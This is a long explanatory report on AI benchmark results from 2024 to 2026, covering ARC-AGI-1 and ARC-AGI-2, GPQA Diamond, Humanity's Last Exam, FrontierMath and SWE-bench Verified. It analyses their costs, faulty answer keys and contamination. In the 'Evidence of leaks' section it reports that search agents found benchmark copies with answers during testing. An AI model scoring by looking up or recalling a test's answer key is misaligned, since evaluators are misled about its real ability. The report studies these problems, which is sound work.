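Entrants in the 2024 Kaggle competition could not use GPT-4o or Claude because their programs had to run without internet access. The leading teams instead fine-tuned small open models and used test-time training, in which the system briefly trains the model on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering that puzzle.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. From a puzzle with three demonstrations, the system makes three practice puzzles by hiding the output of each demonstration in turn and keeping the other two as examples. Rotating and mirroring gives eight versions of each practice puzzle, and swapping colours or reordering the demonstrations gives more, up to a limit of 250. The system trains the model on these for a few steps and stores the changes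 in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters used only for this puzzle. The model then solves several rotated or mirrored versions of the real test, and the system returns the answers to their original orientation and takes a vote.

Test-time training with an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% on the public evaluation set. In trials with a much smaller model, it raised accuracy from 5% to 29%. Without the rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies, the model solved 55% fewer tasks. Those copies add no new evidence about a puzzle's rule, but they train the model to assume that the rule still holds when the whole puzzle is turned on its side, which people take for granted. So at least part of the gain comes from supplying a prior, though a fairly general one.

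Test-time training was used on ARC before 2024. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes a version that helped win the 2023 ARCathon, an earlier ARC contest, and later achieved the highest private score on Kaggle in 2024. On the private tasks, voting over transformed versions of each puzzle multiplied the model's accuracy by 2.6, and training on the test puzzles multiplied it by about another three. The team could not win a prize because it did not release its code in time.

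A team called the ARChitects won first place with 53.5%. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, describe how the team added a search over alternative grids to test-time training. A language model normally writes a grid one cell at a time, and one early mistake can make the rest of the grid wrong. The search follows several possible grids, multiplies the probabilities of the cells in each, and abandons a partial grid when the product falls below a threshold. This leaves a short list of complete candidates.

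To choose between these, the system shows the model each candidate in several rotated, mirrored and recoloured versions and multiplies the probabilities the model gives them. The reasoning is that a correct answer should look plausible in every version. If candidate A gets 60% upright and 5% on its side, while candidate B gets 40% both times, the products are 3% for A and 16% for B, so the system submits B.

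In their 2025 paper, Franzen and colleagues report that this method scores 71.6% on the public evaluation set for about two cents a task. That pays for about three minutes on a rented graphics card but does not cover the initial training. The score is not directly comparable with the 53.5%, because the competition used private tasks and limited the hardware. The paper cites a study by Solim LeGris and colleagues in which the average person scored 60.2% on the same public tasks, far below the 97% and 98% that ARC Prize's two early testers scored on the private set.

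### Combining the entries

ARC Prize reported at the end of 2024 that a large ensemble of Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set. An ensemble runs many systems on the same puzzles and pools their answers, which helps if the systems fail on different puzzles, as they often do on ARC. Franzen and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues in which models that wrote programs solved 38% of the public tasks, models that wrote the grid directly solved 43%, and the two together solved 56.75%. Akyürek and colleagues went from 53.0% to 61.9% by adding program-writing models to their own.

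ARC Prize does not explain how its ensemble chose between conflicting answers. If ARC Prize counted a task as solved whenever any entry got it right, 81% is an upper limit that no working system had reached. Even so, cheap methods together could solve far more tasks than the best single entry.

### The o3-preview test

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize presented its test results for the model at the same event. The tested version is now called o3-preview, because OpenAI later released a different model as o3. At OpenAI's request, ARC Prize tested o3-preview with 6 samples per task and with 1,024. The table gives the current cost estimates.

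| Set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Total cost | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $26 | 1.3 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 | 13.8 |
| Public (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 | not given |
| Public (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 | not given |

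With six samples, o3-preview beat Berman's record on the semi-private set by 22 points. With 1,024, it also passed the 85% threshold, but it could not win the grand prize, which was only for open-source systems that ran within Kaggle's limits. ARC Prize says the larger run used about 172 times as much compute. Each sample was about 56,000 tokens long in both semi-private runs, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer reasoning in each one. OpenAI has not published how the system picked its final answers from the samples.

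The cost per solved task was about $35 with six samples ($2,680 for 75.7 tasks) and about $5,200 with 1,024 ($456,000 for 87.5 tasks). The larger run cost $453,320 more and solved 11.8 more tasks, so each additional task cost about $38,000, well above either average.

The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It was 11.8 points on 100 tasks, a little over two standard errors. The standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points if one ignores that both runs used the same tasks. The evidence from the public set is stronger, with a gain of 8.7 points and a standard error of about 2.4.

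ARC Prize had also paid people about $5 per task to solve ARC tasks. Per task, o3-preview cost about five times as much as a person with six samples and about 900 times as much with 1,024. The $5 probably covers more than the time spent solving. *ARC-AGI-3* says that people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task, and $5 for 30 seconds would be $600 an hour. At an ordinary wage, 30 seconds of work would cost well under a dollar, which would make o3-preview's cost a much larger multiple of the human cost.

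### Three prices for the same run

All these dollar figures for o3-preview are estimates. OpenAI never sold the model, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the per-token price of another OpenAI model, and it has twice changed which model's price it uses.

Willison's (2024) *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* noted that ARC Prize originally put the cost of the six-sample run on the public tasks at $6,677. That works out at $60 per million tokens, the price of o1's output. ARC Prize did not give a cost for the larger run, but readers could estimate it by multiplying the smaller run's cost by 172. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high. Gülen (2025) and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* both reported that the estimate for the larger run had risen from about $3,000 to about $30,000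 per task. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

| Estimate made in | Priced as | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The per-task figures in the first two rows are the semi-private token counts multiplied by the price. Each additional solved task costs about $29,000 at o1's price, $288,000 at o1-pro's and $38,000 at the current price. ARC Prize seems to have missed one entry in its latest revision, the public six-sample run, which is still listed at the o1-pro price of $66,772, or $167 a task. At $80 per million tokens, it would cost about $8,900, or $22 a task.

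The dollar amounts are therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, but the ratio between the two semi-private runs is not, because both use the same price per token. The choice of price can also determine whether a result qualifies for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit. The six-sample run on the semi-private tasks was well within that limit at o1's price, would have cost twice the limit at o1-pro's price, and is now within it again.

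After the o3 test, ARC Prize required every reported result to include its cost. It chose cost as a starting point and left open whether another measure of efficiency would be better. It also correctly predicted that the price of such performance would fall dramatically over the following months and years.

### Was it brute force?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set. Chollet's rules permit this, and Kaggle entrants also trained on the training tasks. Chollet had assumed from the beginning that test-takers could study these tasks, but he intended them mainly for practice and development and did not expect practice on them to help people. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so outsiders could not tell how much of the 75.7% score came from it.

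What the training covered is also somewhat uncertain. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes it more loosely as 75% of the "ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that included some of the public evaluation tasks, the scores of 82.8% and 91.5% would be unreliable. The semi-private scores would be more reliable, since those tasks were never public.

A model can also gain an unfair advantage without seeing any test task. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The test puzzles would then resemble ones the model had practised. ARC Prize believes that this has happened with later models, deliberately or not. It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's own mapping of numbers to colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.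 Chollet had wanted to prevent this kind of "buying", but there is no direct evidence that it happened with o3-preview.

Chollet raised a more basic objection in his 2019 paper, where he wrote that a test like ARC was not suitable for systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. A language model is trained on much of the web, including a great deal of geometry and computer code, so its score is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score from a system with only Core Knowledge. But GPT-4 was also trained on much of the web and scored close to zero, so general knowledge alone does not explain o3-preview's higher score.

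In December 2024, Chollet argued that o3 was a real advance in adapting to new tasks, in reply to the suspicion that OpenAI had simply spent its way to a high score. He said that no amount of extra computation would have got the same results from GPT-4. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while a second model judges which are promising. In effect, it would be writing a new program for each puzzle, in English instead of Python. He said that this was speculation, and OpenAI had not published the details.

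The six-sample run supports him, because it is hard to call six attempts brute force. Greenblatt needed 2,048 programs per puzzle to reach 43% with GPT-4o. If each program was 500 tokens long, that is about a million tokens per puzzle, three times what o3-preview used to reach 75.7%. Greenblatt also had software to check the programs against the demonstrations, whereas o3-preview, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, could only check its answers by reasoning about them. Some of the difference may come from o3-preview's training on ARC.

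The 1,024-sample run fits the description better. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 is a little over seven doublings, and each added about 1.6 points. Greenblatt gained more per doubling, although gains naturally shrink as a score nears the maximum. The Kaggle ensemble's 81% also shows that scores in this range don't require a single system with a general ability to adapt.

ARC Prize did not claim that o3-preview was artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can learn whatever a person can. The larger run still failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find very easy. Solving a puzzle once is also only limited evidence that a system has learned the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether systems that do well on ARC-AGI-1 can apply the rules they infer to closely related problems.

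### The o3 that went on sale

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same semi-private tasks. The model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, compared with 75.7% for the cheaper December run. The medium run returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. The model got about 57% of the 93 right.

At high effort, the model often timed out and returned only 37 answers, 82% of them correct. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of about 30%, which would be just as misleading about what the model could do with enough time.

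According to OpenAI, this was a different model from o3-preview. It could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products and had not trained it directly on ARC. It also had less computation for each answer. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and ARC Prize's tests could not separate their effects. OpenAI had achieved the December result with a special model and a large budget, and customers still could not buy that performance four months later.

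Even so, 53% was the highest score ARC Prize had measured for a publicly available model, while models that produced a single chain of thought mostly scored about 30% or less. ARC Prize had said in December that ARC-AGI-1 was becoming saturated, but in April it found the benchmark more useful for comparing current models than its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored below 3% at both low and medium effort.

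## Expert-level exams and their faulty or leaked questions, 2023 to 2026

ARC-AGI-1 requires nothing people learn at school, but in the same years other researchers wrote exams that only specialists could answer. Three became standard: GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science, Humanity's Last Exam for general academic knowledge, and FrontierMath for mathematics up to research level.

| Exam | Questions | Score near launch | Score in 2026 |
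|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | mid-90s |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | about 8% (o1, early 2025) | 61.4%, text-only questions (Claude Opus 5.5, September) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 50, later 43 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, corrected set (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

### GPQA Diamond

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. A second specialist in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist answered the new version. Experts in other fields then tried the questions with unrestricted web access. They spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 65% for the specialists and 25% for guessing.

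The original paper raises the specialists' score to 74% by discounting clear mistakes that they recognised as their own. This adjustment reveals little about how many GPQA questions are faulty, although *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as leaving out questions that the specialists later found flawed.

GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions that the specialist validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also makes the validators' scores on Diamond an unfair human baseline. In 2024, OpenAI recruited other people with PhDs to provide a baseline, and they scored about 70%.

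Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59% on GPQA Diamond in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 78% that September. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, which leaves about 6 points to gain. Because the test has only 198 questions, a lead of less than 5 points between two models at this level may be due to chance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and runs its own benchmarks, called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index for the same reason.

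### Humanity's Last Exam

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents it as the final academic exam of its kind, with questions that each have a single verifiable answer that can't be looked up quickly. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI. About 41% of the exam is mathematics. Other questions involve translating part of a Roman tombstone inscription or knowing about hummingbird bones.

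The organisers used adversarial filtering, automatically rejecting any submission that leading models got right. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that more than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Specialists reviewed these, and the organisers kept 2,500. They also tested the questions on models with web search and removed some as a result. According to Scale Labs, they replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve.

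When the exam launched, o1 had the best score, about 8%. The paper on the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature* a year later. By then, the Center for AI Safety had measured 38.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 29.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 25.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, Jeon Hye-jin (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo*. Two weeks later, the record was 48.4%, held by Gemini 3 Deep Think.

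At launch, "Humanity's Last Exam" called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Whether they did depends on what help a model may use. In July 2025, xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, but only on the text questions, with web search, a code tool and several copies of the model working in parallel.

Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science. Nobody could score 90% on the whole exam, since a classicist who can read the tombstone inscription is unlikely to know much about hummingbird bones. A model that scores 61% therefore does far better than any one person would, but worse than a panel with a specialist for every subject.

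### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems and reviewed one another's work. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in mid-2025, contains research-level problems.

Every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, often a large whole number, that software can check, because a person would have to grade a proof. In the test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns the answer, and it gets no partial credit. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it must answer in its next message, and the session ends at a million tokens.

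The best evidence on human performance comes from a contest that Epoch AI held in 2025. About 40 mathematicians in eight teams had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from the lower tiers. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%. A single problem can take a specialist hours, so the time limit probably held the teams back more than the model.

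When the benchmark launched, the best models scored below 2%. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed over 25% for o3, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the o3 released four months later. As with ARC-AGI-1, the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI may have allowed more computation in its own test. The two tests may also have used different problems, since an early version of the benchmark had 180 and a later one had 290.

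The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, which is two or three of the 48 problems Epoch AI kept private. GPT-5 Pro got 13% that autumn, and GPT-5.2 Pro got 31% in January 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 41 private problems, so it must have solved 40 of them. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated the same month.

### What a 5% error rate does to a score

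Faulty answer keys lower the ceiling here as they did on ImageNet. If 10 of an exam's 200 keys are wrong, a system that knows every answer gets 190 marks, or 95%. More generally,

measured score = a(1 − e) + me

where a is the system's accuracy on sound questions, e the share of faulty questions and m the share of those on which its answer happens to match the faulty key. With e = 5% and no lucky matches, a system with 40% accuracy loses 2 points and one with 100% loses 5. Errors therefore squeeze the best systems together, just where people most want to tell them apart.

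A system can score slightly higher on a multiple-choice exam. If the ten faulty questions have no correct option and the system picks one of four at random, it gains two or three marks and scores about 96%.

If 5% of an exam's questions have wrong answer keys, a system that scores 98% must have matched the wrong key on at least 60% of them. Either the error rate is lower than people think, or the system makes the same mistakes as the question writers, or it has seen the key.

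Models score about 95% on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that only a few percent of its answer keys are wrong, provided the models have not memorised them. Two specialists checked each question, which seems to have kept errors low.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, the nonprofit FutureHouse claimed that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflict with published research. It used an AI agent to check 321 questions against the scientific literature, and human specialists then checked a sample of 150. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting about a millisecond, and theory predicts that it would be a solid rather than a gas.

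FutureHouse blamed the review process. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. Writers had to produce questions that models got wrong, and a question whose official answer was false would reliably meet that requirement.

The exam's makers responded with their own reviews, which found that experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. They put the rate for the whole public exam at about 15%. Some of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from definitions, since the lower figure counts answers that experts disagreed with and the higher one counts answers that papers contradicted. Neither kind of conflict proves that an answer is wrong.

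Guo's formula for filtered benchmarks shows how easily this could have happened. About 19% of the attempted submissions (13,000 of 70,000) passed the model filter. If questions with wrong answers nearly always passed, a 3% error rate among submissions would have become 16% among those that passed. The later review by specialists should have caught some of these errors, so the rate among submissions may have been higher than 3%.

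If every disputed answer is wrong, the ceiling on the whole exam is about 85%. Experts would then struggle to score 90% in their own fields, so at least one of these figures must be slightly off. But 61.4% is far below both, and Humanity's Last Exam could still distinguish between the best models in September 2026, though it may not for long.

Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a smaller version that its *AI Model Evaluations* describes as refined and updated. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October, about 7 points above its result on the original's text questions. The higher score would make sense if the refinement removed faulty questions, but HLE-Diamond also includes images and may differ in difficulty.

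### The FrontierMath correction

In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had faulty grading software and the other had a faulty problem statement. Epoch AI regraded old answers to the first problem. For the second, it retested every model that had scored over 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Two problems out of 48 are worth about 4 percentage points, nearly as much as the best model's entire score six months earlier.

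On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June, after people had reviewed the whole set.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
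| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The highest possible score on the original Tier 4 would have been 62% if no correct solution to a faulty problem had earned a mark. The actual maximum was probably higher, because some errors in a problem's wording don't change the expected answer. Correcting the set raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

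Epoch AI's correction of 12 private problems can explain only a modest part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. The best model of July 2025 had solved at most three of the private problems. Even if it had also answered all 12 of the corrected problems correctly, which is very unlikely, it would have scored 15 of 41, or 37%.

AI-assisted review may catch some errors more readily than others. Reviewers have reason to check an answer key when strong models agree on a different answer, but not when the models share the mathematician's mistake. The corrected set may therefore still contain some errors that raise models' scores, and Epoch AI's human reviewers would have to find those without any signal from the models.

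### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Coding tests can be faulty too, even though they are graded by running the submitted code instead of comparing it with an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in an open-source Python project. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI created this benchmark in 2024 by paying software developers to remove bad tasks from a larger one.

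In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject working solutions. Some tests require implementation details that the task never mentions, such as a particular function name. Others check for features that the task doesn't specify.

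The 59.4% fault rate applies only to tasks that a strong model found difficult, where faults are more common. The faulty tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the other 418 tasks are sound and the flawed tests reject every honest solution, the maximum honest score is 83.6%. The best published scores at the time were around 81%, so OpenAI had good grounds for saying that the benchmark no longer usefully measured progress in coding.

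Two months later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a score that requires passing at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks. The flawed tests evidently accepted some solutions, and a capable model might infer an unstated function name from the style of the surrounding code. The original fix, which has been public for years, might also have been in the model's training data.

### Evidence of leaks

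OpenAI tested for such memorization in the same audit by having one model question others about the tasks over several turns. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description. This is strong evidence that the tasks were in the training data. It doesn't show how many points the models gained from this, because a model that had seen a fix might also have been able to work it out unaided.

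A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. In August 2025, Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested search agents on three benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark with its answers on Hugging Face. Blocking the site reduced accuracy on those questions by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the overall score would fall by less than half a point. Leaked copies on other sites would add to this effect.

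FrontierMath's problems are not public, but OpenAI paid for their development and has access to many of them. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 result, and some contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself.

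Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out set, which OpenAI had never received. That is 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the problems OpenAI had. One would expect the reverse if OpenAI had trained on the solutions, though the numbers are too small to prove much.

Astra's result is better evidence. If Epoch AI held out the same 20 problems as before, at least 13 of them remained after the correction removed seven Tier 4 problems. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved at least 12 of those 13. OpenAI's access to solutions for the other problems therefore can't explain Astra's score of 97.6%.

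### Artificial Analysis switches to private questions

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index that AI companies often cite. Artificial Analysis says it announced version 5 on 27 October 2026. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that, for the first time, 60% of the weight is on benchmarks with private questions or hidden answers, which is meant to limit contamination.

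Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Most of the weight is on long tasks in which the model uses software, such as a simulated business project with thousands of files. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% and is the only benchmark in the index derived from any of the three exams.

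Some models' scores changed a lot between versions 4.3 and 5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3 in early September. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra rose to 57 and Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 49, according to a table published by Google DeepMind. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59.

ITHome also reports that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, widened from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap is to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights. The best models with released weights scored 32, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

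ITHome concludes that the new version removed points that open models had gained by optimising for public questions, but its figures don't show this. It calls the gaps on HLE-Diamond and a science benchmark the most glaring. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. But Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond as a public test, so private questions can't explain that gap. The new version also gives much more weight to long practical tasks, at which open models may be worse. Separating these causes would require old and new questions of the same type and difficulty, some public and some private.

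The lead changed again within weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* noted later that month that the model led only at maximum reasoning effort. One setting lower, it tied its closest rivals at 62.

By then the developers were reporting scores on other benchmarks instead of the three exams. Google's table for Gemini 4 has 17 benchmarks, and none of them is GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierMath. The benchmarks Mowshowitz lists from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 don't include them either.

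### What is left to test

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, isn't alarmed by any of this. On an Epoch AI podcast, he pointed out that sudden jumps in ability had made sets of benchmarks obsolete at least twice before, around GPT-4 and again with the first reasoning models, and that researchers came up with harder ones each time. Some carefully made benchmarks also last a while. GPQA came out before anyone anticipated today's reasoning models and, by his estimate, was not really saturated until the winter of 2025, two years later.

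Burnham also thinks a saturated benchmark is useful. Even if models score 100% on the day of release, people learn that models can do those tasks, where before they had only a vague impression. He accepts that good benchmarks now cost more, but suggests judging the expense against AI companies' revenue. His test of whether benchmarking is still possible is whether there is a task you want done today that you can't get an AI system to do in half a day of trying. Such a task could be the basis for a benchmark.

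The interviewer's best objection was that if a benchmark takes six months to build, models may have caught up before it is finished. Burnham proposed releasing small trial versions early and abandoning those that models solve at once. His colleague Tom Adamczewski was less confident. He had been building MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate an existing program by reading its documentation and observing how it behaves, without seeing its code. He had expected it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before he released it. At the time, they still could not recreate the largest programs, which had around 100,000 lines of code, but he guessed that a bigger token budget might be enough.

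Burnham's test shows that there will be things to measure as long as AI systems fail at anything, but not that anyone can grade them cheaply or reliably. GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath all used short, checkable answers to keep grading easy, and two of the three still had a large share of disputed or faulty questions.

Epoch AI says reasoning benchmarks used to rely on tasks that met four conditions: they were text-only, took at most a few hours, had answers that were easy to grade, and were ones where human experts did better than the models. It argues that tasks meeting all four conditions have run out, but that dropping any one condition leaves plenty of room for new benchmarks.

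Hard tests are easiest to make with images. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. For work that is hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using contests in which people already judge one another, as when the official markers of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions. Tests can also use problems that nobody has solved, as *FrontierMath: Open Problems* does. A program can check the solutions, so nobody needs to know the answers in advance.

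Epoch AI was more cautious about tests that use very long texts, asking in May whether they were nearing the end of their usefulness. Claude Mythos had by then scored 80% on one such test, GraphWalks, which fills a model's input with a huge network of connections and asks it to trace paths. Earlier models had scored below 40%. By the end of October, Google DeepMind was reporting 96.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

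## ARC-AGI-2, 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize published ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, keeping the puzzle format of the first ARC-AGI. The released version of OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first benchmark and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

### What changed in the puzzles

Chollet and his colleagues began work on a successor in late 2021, partly because the first version was more vulnerable to brute force than it had seemed. The winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks, but according to ARC Prize, the entries together solved 49%, mostly by variations on the same program search. The private tasks were also becoming a less reliable test, because every contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 and entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a little about the tasks, since an entrant can change a program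 and see whether the score changes.

ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private evaluation tasks. They have larger grids and more objects than ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and usually combine several rules. In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, rescale some coloured shapes and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one ended up. Finding rules this long by trying every possible program takes a lot of computation, because a library of 100 operations allows a trillion six-step programs.

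ARC Prize found that AI systems had particular trouble with symbols whose meaning is defined inside the puzzle. In one task, coloured rectangles with holes show which colour to give other shapes with the same number of holes. The simplified one-row version below uses length instead of holes, with G for grey, R for red, B for blue and Y for yellow.

```
Demonstration 1:   R . B B | G G . G . G G   →   B B . R . B B
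Demonstration 2:   B . R R | G . G G . G     →   B . R R . B
Test:              R R . Y | G G . G . G     →   ?
```

The cells to the left of the bar are a key showing which colour goes with which length, and the key changes from one grid to the next. "Colour single cells red and pairs blue" therefore explains the first demonstration but gets every colour wrong in the second. A solver that treats the left side as part of the pattern will never find the rule. Applying the key in the test grid gives the answer `R R . Y . Y`.

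In May 2025, no system in ARC Prize's published comparison scored above 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, or three to four of 120 tasks. The ARChitects' winning entry from 2024 scored 56.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and the 2020 winner fell from 17.0% to 1.6%. ARC Prize generally regards scores below 5% as noise, so the order of these systems means very little.

### What the human score means

ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people, mostly in a conference space in San Diego. They worked alone for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for each task they solved. ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people had solved all or part of it within two attempts. It also divided the tasks among the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that average human accuracy on the three sets differed by no more than one percentage point. Participants' professions and their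 experience with mathematics or programming were not clearly related to how well they did.

The average person scored 60% to 75%, depending on the calculation, well below the testers' combined 100%. People solved 62% of everything they attempted, including tasks that ARC Prize later dropped. On the final tasks, they solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task. ARC Prize has also reported an average of 60% on its website.

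An online critique, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates a human baseline of about 53% on the semi-private tasks. It divides the number of people who solved each task, about 4.8 as read from a chart, by the nine or ten who tried it, according to ARC Prize's announcement. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the 66% figure. If 4.8 and 66% are both right, only about seven people tried each task, rather than the nine or ten announced.

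All these averages probably understate what people could do with more time. ARC Prize counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a puzzle after a brief look counted as failing it. Participants earned $5 per solved task in a fixed 90 minutes, so according to the critique, they had a reason to skip hard ones.

### From 3% to above 90%

The table shows how the best scores rose, along with some cheaper systems for comparison.

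| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Verified by ARC Prize? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | not given | Yes |
| September 2025 | Berman's program | 29.4% | $30.40 | Yes |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | Yes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Yes |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45% | $77.16 | Yes |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 | Yes |
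| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 | Yes |
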